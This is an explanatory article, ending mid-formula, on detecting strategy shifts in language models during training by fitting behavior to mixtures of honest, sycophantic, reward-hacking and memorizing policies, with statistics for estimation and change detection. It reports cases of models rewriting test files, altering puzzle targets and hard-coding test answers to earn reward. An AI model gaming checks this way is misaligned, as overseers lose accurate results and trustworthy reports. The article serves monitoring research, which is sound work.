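# Tracking strategy shifts during training by fitting behavior to mixtures of candidate policies

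## What does it mean to describe a model as a mixture of strategies?

A language model changes throughout its training, and the scores that developers plot do not always show how. To describe the change, developers can list in advance a few strategies the model might follow, such as answering honestly, agreeing with the user or cheating on the test, and then work out which blend of them, called a mixture, best matches the model's responses. Repeating this with copies of the model from different points in training shows how the mixture changes. If an unwanted strategy's share starts to grow, developers might notice before the behavior becomes common.

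*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small coding environment to show why the score is not enough to tell which strategy a model used. The model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. It can write to both the solution file and the file containing the test that checks it, so it can pass by finding the expression or by altering the puzzle or the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers also compute a true reward by checking the arithmetic themselves, but they withhold it from training. A response that earns the training reward but not the true one counts as reward hacking.

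In an invented example, an early copy of a model solves the puzzle in 69 of 100 attempts, tampers in 1 and fails in 30. A later copy from the same training run solves it in 40, tampers in 30 and fails in 30. Both pass 70% of the time, so the reward curve is level between them. The shift was larger in the real runs. After fine-tuning on examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of the models went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80–90% of responses, and the training reward climbed while the true reward collapsed.

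### Training with a grader

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the word for the model being trained. A rollout is one response, or one whole attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces rollouts, a grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a second model that estimates what people would prefer, or a program that runs tests.

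*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards. Rollouts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The size of the push is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (*COPO*, 2025). Suppose four of eight rollouts pass and earn 1, the other four earn 0, and one of the passes came from tampering. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every pass, including the tampered one, gets a push of +1.

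Graders of this kind ignore how the model reached the result, sometimes by design. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct, and did not constrain the reasoning. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In software tasks, the same freedom leaves more room for cheating. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, point out that tests evaluate only the final state of the code, so an agent can pass by looking up the original fix or modifying the tests. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) notes that training then reinforces the trick just as it would a real solution.

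The problem is older than language models. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat-racing agent that never finished the course but scored on average 20% higher than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that today's agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves.

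Comparing two policies takes some measure of how far apart their predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log[ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over responses y produced by p, of the logarithm of p(y)/q(y). It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows when q gives a low probability to responses that p produces often. If the invented rollouts above are sorted into solved, tampered and failed, the divergence of the later checkpoint from the earlier one is about 0.80, in natural logarithms, but it is zero if they are sorted only into passed and failed. KL is only loosely a distance, since swapping the two checkpoints gives 0.34 instead of 0.80. Trainers also use it to limit how far a policy moves from its starting point. Lambert describes a penalty on the divergence between the policy and a frozen copy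 of that starting point, though many recent reasoning runs leave the penalty out.

### Four candidate strategies

A candidate strategy is a policy that someone writes down or builds in advance as one hypothesis about how the model behaves. Suppose a user wants a function that returns the median of a list. The user supplies a test file and says, wrongly, that the list doesn't need to be sorted because the median is the entry in the middle. Four strategies would respond roughly as follows.

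| Candidate strategy | Rule | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Give the answer the evidence supports, by means the designers intended | Sorts the list, takes the middle value or the average of the middle two, and tells the user why sorting matters |
| Sycophantic | Give the answer the user seems to want | Returns the middle entry of the unsorted list and agrees that sorting is unnecessary |
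| Reward-hacking | Get high reward through actions the designers did not intend | Rewrites the test file so that every test passes |
| Memorizing | Respond from stored training cases, not from a rule that holds for new ones | Reproduces code from a similar training task that only had lists of odd length |

This is a diagnostic prompt: the candidate strategies predict clearly different responses to it. Most prompts are less helpful. If this one left out the user's remark and involved only odd-length lists, the honest, sycophantic and memorizing strategies would all produce much the same code, and more rollouts would not help separate them.

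The names in the table can also refer to more than one policy. Khalifa and colleagues found that two of their models differed in how they did their "reward-hacking". When the larger one hacked, it almost always overrode the check in the test file. The smaller one never touched that file and instead changed the target number to something it could reach. A candidate strategy that consisted only of edits to the test file would have missed all of the smaller model's hacks, which made up around 60% of its responses. "Memorizing" is also ambiguous. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) splits language models' answers into reasoning, memorization and random guessing, and uses "memorization" to mean relying on learned habits about the position of the answer.

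All four strategies describe what a model does, not why. A model that tampers with a test may or may not be reward-seeking, which is the term researchers use for acting on some belief about what the grader rewards.

### The mixture formula

With K candidate strategies in hand, the description of a checkpoint is

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_k w_k · π_k(y|x), where every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1

The probability p(y | x) that the checkpoint under study gives response y to prompt x is approximately a weighted sum of the probabilities that the candidate strategies give to the same response. Candidate k gives it probability π_k(y | x) and has mixture weight w_k. The weights sum to one, so one can rise only if another falls. The sum is approximate because a handful of hand-made candidates can't be expected to reproduce a language model exactly.

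Suppose the weights are 0.70 for honest, 0.05 for sycophantic, 0.20 for reward-hacking and 0.05 for memorizing, and that the reward-hacking candidate rewrites the test file in 90% of its responses to the median request. The other candidates never do. Under the formula, the probability of a rewritten test file is 0.20 × 0.90, or 18%.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, use this formula for language models under reinforcement learning, with one set of weights for all prompts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, let the weights vary with the problem. Using a single set of weights means claiming that the same mixture describes behavior on every prompt. If the weights can change freely from prompt to prompt, they will fit almost any behavior the candidates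 can express, so they do little to predict behavior on the next prompt.

In Li and colleagues' mixture, y is a whole response, as if the model picked a strategy at the start and stayed with it. When the same mixture is used to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the weights shift as the response unfolds, following Bayes' rule. Each strategy's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the text so far, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For example, if reward-hacking starts with a weight of 0.20, and the response opens with a command to edit the test file that has probability 0.5 under reward-hacking and 0.01 under every other strategy, the weight on reward-hacking rises to about 0.93.

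Language models can learn to behave this way. Li and colleagues trained models on an equal, unlabeled mix of two search methods, one that explores a problem level by level and one that follows each branch to its end. With enough data, the larger models used each method about half the time and almost never switched methods partway through a problem.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) blends the strategies' next-token predictions. A weight of 0.20 means that a strategy contributes a fifth of each prediction, not that it governs one response in five.

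Behavior share is the fraction of rollouts labeled with a given behavior. It equals the mixture weight of the corresponding strategy, apart from sampling noise, if each strategy always shows its own behavior and never another's, and the labels contain no errors. Barzdukas and colleagues met these conditions by training a model to imitate two policies, "Alice" and "Bob", whose responses begin by stating the name. They could then measure the weight on Alice by counting how often "I am Alice" appeared.

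Ordinary rollouts are not labeled by strategy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sorts coding rollouts into correct, hacking and other, but the accuracy of such labels depends on the detector. If a detector catches 90% of tampering and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, a true weight of 0.20 gives a behavior share of 0.22, which is close enough for most purposes. A true weight of 0.01 gives a share of about 0.06, almost six times the true value. Labeling errors therefore distort the estimate most while the unwanted strategy is still rare, which is when a warning would be most useful. Where labels are unreliable or the strategies overlap, the weights have to be estimated with a statistical fit.

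### What a good fit can support

If the KL divergence between a checkpoint and its mixture is small, people might conclude that the mixture summarizes the model's behavior, that it predicts behavior on new prompts, or that the network contains a separate mechanism for each strategy. Each of these claims needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

A mixture of strategies can serve as a summary of a model's behavior if it closely matches the model's predictions on the prompts used for the fit. Park and colleagues trained a small network to continue sequences of symbols from random processes, wrote down four algorithms that could do the task, and found weights that brought the blend to nearly zero KL divergence from the network's predictions. The fit could have failed, since a gap would have remained if the network had been doing something else. But a close match shows only that these four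 algorithms are enough to describe the behavior used in the fit, and another set might describe it as well.

Testing whether a mixture predicts behavior requires fitting the weights on some inputs and applying them unchanged to others. Park and colleagues also did this, fitting the weights on sequences from processes used in training and applying them to processes that were not. The mixture tracked the network's performance on the new processes, including a period when the network got worse on them while still improving on the old ones. An early warning needs weights that carry over in this way, because developers can check only some prompts. This is probably much harder to achieve in a language model, whose prompts differ from each other far more than these sequences do. A weight of 0.20 on reward-hacking in coding tasks is no reason, by itself, to expect the same weight in medical advice.

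A behavioral fit can warn of a strategy shift without showing that the network implements the candidate strategies internally. No behavioral fit can show that, so testing it requires examining the network's internals. At points where their fit favored an algorithm that retrieves the training processes, Park and colleagues looked for neurons that stored those processes. With four processes in training, the match was clearly better for those than for unseen ones (an average KL of 0.09 against 0.17). With 64, it was only slightly better (0.11 against 0.13). They call this evidence preliminary and leave causal tests to future work.

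The best reason for caution in interpreting mixture weights comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). In that study, a two-layer network learned to label handwritten characters. At first it copied the label from a matching example in the prompt. Later it relied on pairings stored during training and used the prompt only to determine which labels were available. In behavioral tests, one strategy rose as the other fell, just as two competing weights would. But when the researchers put the final version of the second layer into earlier checkpoints, behavior hardly changed, except at the very start of training. The change in strategy came from the first layer, and both strategies used the same second layer. The early strategy also needed the slow growth of the later one to appear. A mixture could therefore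 fit this network's behavior at every checkpoint without its two weights corresponding to two separate parts of the network.

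## How are the weights estimated and an onset dated?

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) show the whole fitting procedure on a small scale in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, which estimates how much of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences came from ChatGPT. They collected older reviews known to be written by people, had a language model review papers under the same instructions, and measured how often each adjective appeared in each set. These frequencies gave them a human candidate and an AI candidate. They checked that the fit recovered the correct weights on mixtures they had made themselves, then applied it to new reviews. The estimated weight on the AI candidate was 10.6% of sentences at one conference and 16.9% at another. They never classified individual reviews as human or AI-written, and their estimates had less than a third of the error of methods that do.

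To track a model during training, the developer follows the same steps with rollouts instead of reviews, repeats them at each checkpoint, and tests whether the mixture weights have changed.

### Building and checking the candidates

Each candidate must assign a probability to every response, or at least to every kind of response that matters. In small artificial tasks, a researcher can write these probabilities as a formula, as Park and colleagues did for their symbol sequences. Nobody has a formula for sycophancy in a language model, but a developer can instead use a copy of the starting model with an added instruction, such as to agree with the user whatever the evidence. The developer runs each rollout through this copy and records the probability of every token. The developer can also use a copy fine-tuned on examples of the strategy, which requires a training run but doesn't depend on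 how well the model follows an instruction.

The probability of a whole response is awkward to use, though, because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences compound. If one candidate predicts the wording slightly better, by an average of 0.05 in log probability per token, then over 500 tokens it makes the response more probable by a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion. The fit would assign the response to that candidate with near certainty, whatever strategy produced it. It is usually safer to reduce each response to the features that distinguish the strategies. Liang and colleagues kept only the adjectives. For a multiple-choice question, the chosen option may be enough.

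The least resource-intensive approach uses a labeler instead of candidate models. The labeler is a program or a second model that reads each response and marks whether it shows the behavior. Deng and colleagues labeled their coding rollouts with fixed rules. In one of their environments, the model could write the function that tested its own code. The rules classify that function as harmful if, for example, it passes a placeholder that only returns 0 or rejects a solution known to be correct. A rollout with a harmful test function counts as hacking even when the rest of its code works. A more lenient rule would give a lower behavior share for the same rollouts.

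Any set of candidates needs to be tested on data where the true weights are known. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran the same kind of fit on journal abstracts from 2021, before researchers had ChatGPT, so the true weight on AI writing should have been zero. The average estimate was 0.044. With a single pair of candidates for all of science, the estimates ranged from below 0.01 in mathematics and physics to 0.17 in economics and management, where people already wrote more like a language model. Using separate candidates for each country and field cut the standard deviation between groups from 0.052 to 0.016 but left the average about the same. A developer who estimates a weight of 0.04 on reward hacking therefore needs to know what weight the same candidates give on rollouts from the same kind of task that contain no hacking.

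### Choosing the prompts

The fit needs diagnostic prompts, on which the candidate policies give different answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) measures sycophancy with such prompts. Each is a multiple-choice arithmetic question with a remark that another person suggested a certain option. A model that can do the arithmetic and answers honestly will reject a wrong suggestion, while a sycophantic one will accept it. Both will choose the suggested option when it is right, so only wrong suggestions distinguish the two policies.

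A model can also pick the suggested option by miscalculating. To correct for this, Soubki and colleagues asked each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it, then subtracted how often it picked that answer when the hint suggested another. Miscalculations should be about equally common in both versions, so they cancel.

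The researchers also used the same 512 questions throughout training, because a harder batch at one checkpoint could look like a change in the model. The sampling settings need to stay the same too, since a lower temperature (the setting that controls how random the responses are) makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer.

### Maximizing the likelihood

With the rollouts in hand, the developer looks for the weights that make them most probable. For responses y_1 to y_n, given to prompts x_1 to x_n, this means maximizing the log-likelihood:

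L(w) = Σ_i log[ Σ_k w_k · π_k(y_i | x_i) ]

The inner sum is the mixture formula, which gives the probability of one response. The outer sum adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all responses. The candidates are fixed, so only the weights vary. With enough rollouts, maximizing this sum gives the same weights as minimizing the KL divergence of the checkpoint from the mixture.

The standard way to find the maximum is expectation-maximization (EM). Statisticians had devised versions of it many times for special problems before Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) gave it a name and a general theory in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. EM treats the strategy behind each response as missing data. It starts from a guess at the weights and alternates between two steps.

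The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability r_ik that strategy k produced response i:

r_ik = w_k · π_k(y_i | x_i) / Σ_j w_j · π_j(y_i | x_i)

Suppose the current weights are 0.9 for honest and 0.1 for hacking, and a response has probability 0.02 under the honest strategy and 0.10 under the hacking strategy. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for honest and 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 for hacking, so the probability that the response came from hacking is 0.010/0.028, or 0.36. The response is five times as likely under hacking, but the honest strategy is still the better guess because its weight is nine times as large.

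The maximization step sets each weight to the average of these probabilities over all the responses. The response above adds 0.36 to the hacking total and 0.64 to the honest total. The next expectation step uses the new weights, and the two steps repeat until the weights stop changing. Every candidate needs a starting weight above zero, because a weight that starts at zero stays at zero.

Dempster and colleagues proved that no round of EM lowers the likelihood. EM can still get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest, but not when only the weights vary, because the log-likelihood is then concave and has no lower peaks. More than one set of weights can reach the maximum, however. If two candidates predict the same responses to every prompt, no amount of data will determine how to divide the weight between them.

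In an invented example with two strategies, the honest strategy picks the hinted option on 5% of questions with a wrong hint, by miscalculating, and the sycophantic strategy picks it on 90%. At one checkpoint, 44 of 200 responses follow the hint. Starting from equal weights, EM estimates the sycophantic strategy's weight at 0.28 after one round, then at 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, where it settles.

With only two strategies and a yes-or-no outcome, there is a shortcut. If w is the weight on sycophancy, the expected share of responses that follow the hint is

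0.05 · (1 − w) + 0.90 · w = 0.05 + 0.85w

Setting this equal to the observed share of 0.22 gives w = (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.20, the same answer that EM reached.

### How large is the error?

Another 200 responses from the same checkpoint would give a slightly different count. The standard error of a share p from n independent responses is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.029 here. Dividing by 0.85 gives a standard error of about 0.034 for the weight, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.27.

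The 0.85 is the gap between the rates at which the two strategies follow the hint, and it largely determines how useful a prompt is. When the hint is right, the honest strategy might pick the hinted option 80% of the time and the sycophantic one 90%, a gap of only 0.10. For the same true weight of 0.20, the standard error from 200 responses rises to 0.27, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Matching the precision of the wrong-hint questions would take about 12,000 responses.

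These figures assume that the responses are independent. If the 200 responses instead came from 25 questions with eight rollouts each, they would carry less information than responses to 200 separate questions, because responses to the same question tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rollouts per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows from 0.034 to 0.073. *evalci* (2026), which presents a library for comparing language models, cites work showing that the corrected error can be more than three times the uncorrected one. A developer with a fixed budget is generally better off asking more questions and sampling fewer rollouts for each.

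### Correcting for a labeler's mistakes

The same arithmetic corrects for a labeler that makes errors. The 90% becomes the share of tampered responses that the labeler catches, and the 5% becomes the share of clean responses that it wrongly flags:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' responses. When the true share is 0.01, these error rates cause a nearly sixfold overestimate, which the correction removes.

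The result is accurate only if the error rates used to compute it are accurate. If the labeler flags 6% of clean responses but the developer believes it flags 5%, the formula gives a share of 0.012 even when there is no tampering. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) concludes more generally that false positives are the main source of bias when a behavior is rare.

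Developers can estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that both people and the labeler have judged. That adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share θ as

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flagged share of n rollouts, q₁ is the fraction of m₁ tampered calibration responses that the labeler flags, and q₀ is the fraction of m₀ clean ones that it does not flag. In the running example, with 100 calibration responses of each kind, the standard error rises from 0.034 to 0.041. Labeling more rollouts cannot bring it below 0.022. The same applies to candidate strategies whose rates are estimated from a limited number of samples.

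While θ is small, nearly all of the calibration error comes from the term for clean responses. For an early warning, people's time is therefore better spent checking clean responses than collecting more examples of tampering.

A labeler that misses most of the behavior is a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a transaction agent. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct. A flat line at zero from such a labeler is very weak evidence of how much tampering there is.

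Noise can also push the corrected share below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such values to zero, which is reasonable for a single estimate but creates a small false signal in a series of checkpoints. With a true weight of zero and 200 responses per checkpoint, the adjusted estimates would average about 0.007, so it is better to keep the negative values when testing for a trend.

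Using one calibration set for a whole training run assumes that the labeler's error rates stay constant as the model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for calibrations reused across models. Training seems likely to violate it, since the model may find a way of tampering that is new to the labeler. Periodically checking a fresh sample by hand would show whether the error rates still hold.

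### Testing for a change

Detecting a strategy early means detecting a small weight, which takes many responses. In the wrong-hint example, the developer needs about 1,500 responses for an estimated weight of 0.02 to be three standard errors above zero, with the standard error calculated as if the true weight were zero. With that many responses, a model whose true weight is 0.02 would pass the test only about half the time, because noise lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. Passing nine times out of ten takes about 3,300 responses. A weight of 0.01 takes four times as many.

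Better questions increase sensitivity without requiring more responses. If the honest strategy followed wrong hints 1% of the time instead of 5%, about 280 responses would be enough for the three-standard-error test, though the approximation is rough when the expected count is so low.

A threshold of three standard errors is reasonable because the developer repeats the test at every checkpoint. Over 100 independent checkpoints with no change in the model, a threshold of two standard errors would give at least one false alarm about 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for three.

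Testing each checkpoint separately also wastes information. Four slightly high estimates in a row are much stronger evidence than one, even if none of them passes the threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give it as

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with W_0 = 0

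The score ℓ_t is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data at checkpoint t if the change has happened and their probability if it hasn't. Before a change, the scores are negative on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. Afterwards they are positive on average, so the total climbs. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in sycophancy from 0 to 0.05, which would raise the rate of following wrong hints from 5% to 9.25%. Each response that follows the hint then adds log(0.0925/0.05) = 0.615 to the score, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.046. With 200 responses at each checkpoint and a threshold of 6.9, a run might look like this:

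| Checkpoint | Responses following the hint | Estimated weight | Score | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.006 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.012 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.012 | −3.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.041 | +2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.035 | +1.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.047 | +2.7 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 19 | 0.053 | +3.4 | 9.7 (alarm) |

Testing each checkpoint separately at three standard errors would require 20 responses that follow the hint, so it would have missed the change at all of these checkpoints. CUSUM also estimates when the change began, from the point where its total last rose from zero. Here the alarm comes at checkpoint 7, but the estimated start is between checkpoints 3 and 4.

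A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a shift. With b = 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, false alarms come on average no more than once in 1,000 checkpoints. Lowering b to 3 would have raised the alarm at checkpoint 5, but false alarms could then come as often as about once in 20 checkpoints on average. Xie and colleagues show the same tradeoff in simulated data with a small shift at observation 500. A threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner but gives a false alarm at observation 112.

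When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

delay ≈ |log α| / KL(after‖before)

where α is the false alarm rate and the divergence compares the data after the change with the data before it. In the example this comes to a little over two checkpoints if the weight jumps straight to 0.05. For a jump to 0.02, with the test adjusted to look for it, the delay is about 12 checkpoints. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts how Lorden proved in 1971 that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay.

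That result assumes independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change, and training data fit neither assumption well. If the honest strategy follows wrong hints 7% of the time on these questions but the developer assumed 5%, the scores are slightly positive on average from the start. The total then drifts upward until it sets off an alarm, even though the model hasn't changed. Measuring the starting checkpoint with a large sample helps prevent this. The test also treats correlated responses to the same question as more evidence than they are.

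### Detectable rise or majority?

Dating an onset requires a threshold, and researchers choose very different ones. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which the share of hacking rollouts reaches a threshold τ, which they set to one half. This threshold is convenient for comparing runs. With 200 independent rollouts, the standard error near one half is below 0.04, and small errors in the labeler's false positive rate hardly matter. But by that step, at least half of the model's rollouts are already hacking.

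Developers who want a warning need the date of the first detectable rise, which depends on the sample size and the false alarm rate they accept. A team that samples 3,000 rollouts per checkpoint will date the onset earlier than a team that samples 200 from the same run. The date should therefore be reported with both.

Extra sampling gives more advance warning when the strategy spreads slowly. Suppose the odds of hacking, w/(1 − w), grow by 5% with each training step. The weight w then takes 80 steps to go from 0.02 to 0.50, and 45 steps to go from 0.10 to 0.50. Detecting hacking at a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.10 therefore gives 35 more steps of warning, but takes about 25 times as many responses. If the odds grow by 20% per step, the same extra sampling gives only nine more steps.

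Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the threshold matters. They trained a small language model using a judge with a known bias added, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They tracked the average size of the bonus and the percentage of top-scoring responses with the feature that earned it. They smoothed both signals over five steps and defined onset as the first step at which both passed their thresholds. The percentage covers only top-scoring responses, so it isn't a behavior share. The smoothing at each step also uses the following two steps, so a live monitor would have to wait for them.

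The researchers repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds, which put the required percentage between 15% and 30%. In a run that rewarded certain closing phrases in answers to health questions, all 12 onset dates fell between steps 91 and 95. In a run that rewarded a particular three-part format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the model adopted the format gradually. A developer who chose the thresholds after seeing the results could move that onset by up to 142 steps, which is a good reason to set the thresholds before training starts.

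## Does the method work when the possible strategies are known exactly?

The method has worked most clearly in small artificial tasks, where researchers create the training data and can write each candidate strategy as a formula. For example, Park and colleagues used symbol sequences generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has 10 states and a transition table T, whose entry T[i, j] is the probability of moving from state i to state j.

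The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 of these tables at random, then trained a two-layer Transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states. Each training sequence was a new sample from one of the chains, so the network had almost no chance to memorize sequences, though it could memorize the chains.

### Four ways to predict the next state

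A network can estimate the transition probabilities from the current sequence, which Park and colleagues call inference. This works equally well for chains the network has never seen. Or the network can work out which training chain probably produced the sequence and use the stored table for that chain. This is the memorizing strategy, which they call retrieval. Both strategies can use counts of either single states or pairs of neighboring states, which gives four candidates.

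The two inference candidates are

single-state inference: P(next = j) = n_j / t

pair inference: P(next = j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k)

Here t is the length of the sequence so far, n_j is the number of times state j has appeared, i is the current state, n_ij is the number of times j has followed i, n_i is the number of earlier appearances of i, and k is the number of states. Adding 1 to each pair count keeps transitions that haven't appeared yet from getting a probability of zero.

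Both retrieval candidates use the formula

P(next = j) ∝ Σ_n p_n · L_n · T_n[i, j]

where p_n is the share of training sequences that came from chain n, and L_n measures how well chain n explains the sequence so far. Single-state retrieval computes L_n by multiplying together the chain's long-run frequencies for each state in the sequence. Pair retrieval multiplies the probabilities of each transition instead.

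For example, take a chain with only two states, A and B, and the sequence A B A B A B A B A. Suppose the network trained equally often on two chains, one that switches states 90% of the time and one that switches 40% of the time. The four candidates make clearly different predictions:

| Candidate | Reasoning | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | B makes up 4 of the 9 states | 0.44 |
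| Pair inference | B followed A all 4 times, and (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Single-state retrieval | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so the prediction is the average of 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Pair retrieval | Eight switches in a row almost certainly came from the first chain | 0.90 |

After a very long sequence from either training chain, the two pair-based candidates would make the same predictions, but their predictions differ on a new chain. If the new chain switches 60% of the time, pair inference settles near 0.6, while pair retrieval settles on the stored chain that fits better and predicts 0.4.

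### Fitting the weights

Before fitting a mixture, Park and colleagues ran two tests to see which information the network used. In the first, they shuffled the states in each sequence and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling keeps the single-state counts but destroys the information in pairs, so it worsens predictions only if the network relies on pairs.

The second test was for memorization of the training chains. The researchers gave the network sequences from new chains and compared its predictions with those of the training chains and of an equally large set of random chains. If the network hadn't memorized anything, its predictions should be about as close to the nearest random chain as to the nearest training chain. Together, the tests divided the runs into four regions by number of chains and amount of training. In each region, the network's predictions were closest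 to those of a different candidate.

The researchers then fitted the mixture weights separately at each checkpoint, minimizing

average over sequences of [ p_network − Σ_a w_a · p_a ]²

They could read the network's probabilities directly, so they didn't need to sample responses and run expectation-maximization. Minimizing the KL divergence on 300 sequences from the training chains gave similar weights. The remaining error was typically around 0.001. The largest errors, about 0.005, were still small, but they occurred where one strategy was replacing another, which is the kind of change a monitor would be looking for.

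A close fit would mean little if any set of four candidates could produce one. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four arbitrary candidates, including one that always predicted the same state. The weights on these candidates stayed largely constant through training. When the researchers combined the arbitrary candidates with the original four, the arbitrary ones got weights near zero, and the weights on the original four followed the same pattern as before.

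That is a fairly easy test, since nobody would expect a trained network to behave like the arbitrary candidates. The researchers also tried two more plausible candidates, variants of retrieval that predict from a chain's long-run frequencies instead of its transition table. Neither improved the fit much, but with many training chains, one received a small weight because its predictions overlapped with those of single-state inference. So even in this task, a small weight could reflect similarity between candidates.

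### How the weights changed during training

With 64 training chains, the network started with single-state inference and then switched to pair inference. After about 1,000 steps, pair retrieval slowly began to replace pair inference. This shift is why the network got worse on new chains while still improving on the training chains.

The researchers gave the network the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, which was very unlike its training data. A checkpoint that mostly used pair inference continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After pair retrieval became the main strategy, accuracy fell to a third because the network followed the most similar training chain instead.

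The most encouraging result for monitoring came from a run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding each state's position. The network's error on the training chains fell smoothly, with no sign of a change in strategy, but the mixture weights showed the network moving from single-state retrieval to the two pair-based strategies.

When Park and colleagues applied the weights to new chains, the mixture consistently predicted slightly worse performance than the network achieved. They suggest that the network may use retrieval more on familiar sequences than on unfamiliar ones. If so, weights fitted to training sequences overstate how much the network uses retrieval on other sequences. The network's behavior also depended on sequence length. In a run with 32 chains, retrieval dominated after short sequences but not after longer ones, so the weights describe behavior only at the length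 used for the fit, which was 400 states in most of the evaluations.

### Memorizing and generalizing in three other tasks

Fitting new weights at every checkpoint shows how the mixture changed but doesn't explain the change or predict what will happen next. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to do both. They trained small Transformers on three tasks:

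- In the urn task, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one.
- In linear regression, it sees pairs of inputs and outputs from a noisy linear function and predicts the output for a new input.
- In classification, it sees items with labels and has to label a noisy copy of one of them.

Each task had between 4 and 4,096 training cases, such as urns or linear functions. Wurgaft and colleagues call this number the task diversity, D. They used two candidate predictors, both based on Bayes' rule. The memorizing predictor, M, assumes the current case is one of the D training cases. The generalizing predictor, G, assumes it could be any case from the process that generated the training cases. In linear regression, for instance, M takes a weighted average of the training functions, while G fits a line to the examples using ridge regression, a standard method that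 favors small coefficients.

As an invented example, suppose a network trained on two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, has seen 6 red balls in 10 draws. The first urn is 16 times as likely as the second to have produced them, so M predicts red with probability 0.76. G adds 1 to the count for each color and gets 7/12, or 0.58. If the network predicts 0.65, its weight on M is (0.65 − 0.58)/(0.76 − 0.58), or 0.37 using the unrounded predictions. With 5 red balls in 10 draws, both M and G predict 0.5, so the weight can't be estimated from that sequence.

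To follow this balance through training, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close the network h was to each predictor:

relative distance = ½ · [ 1 + ( d(h, G) − d(h, M) ) / d(G, M) ]

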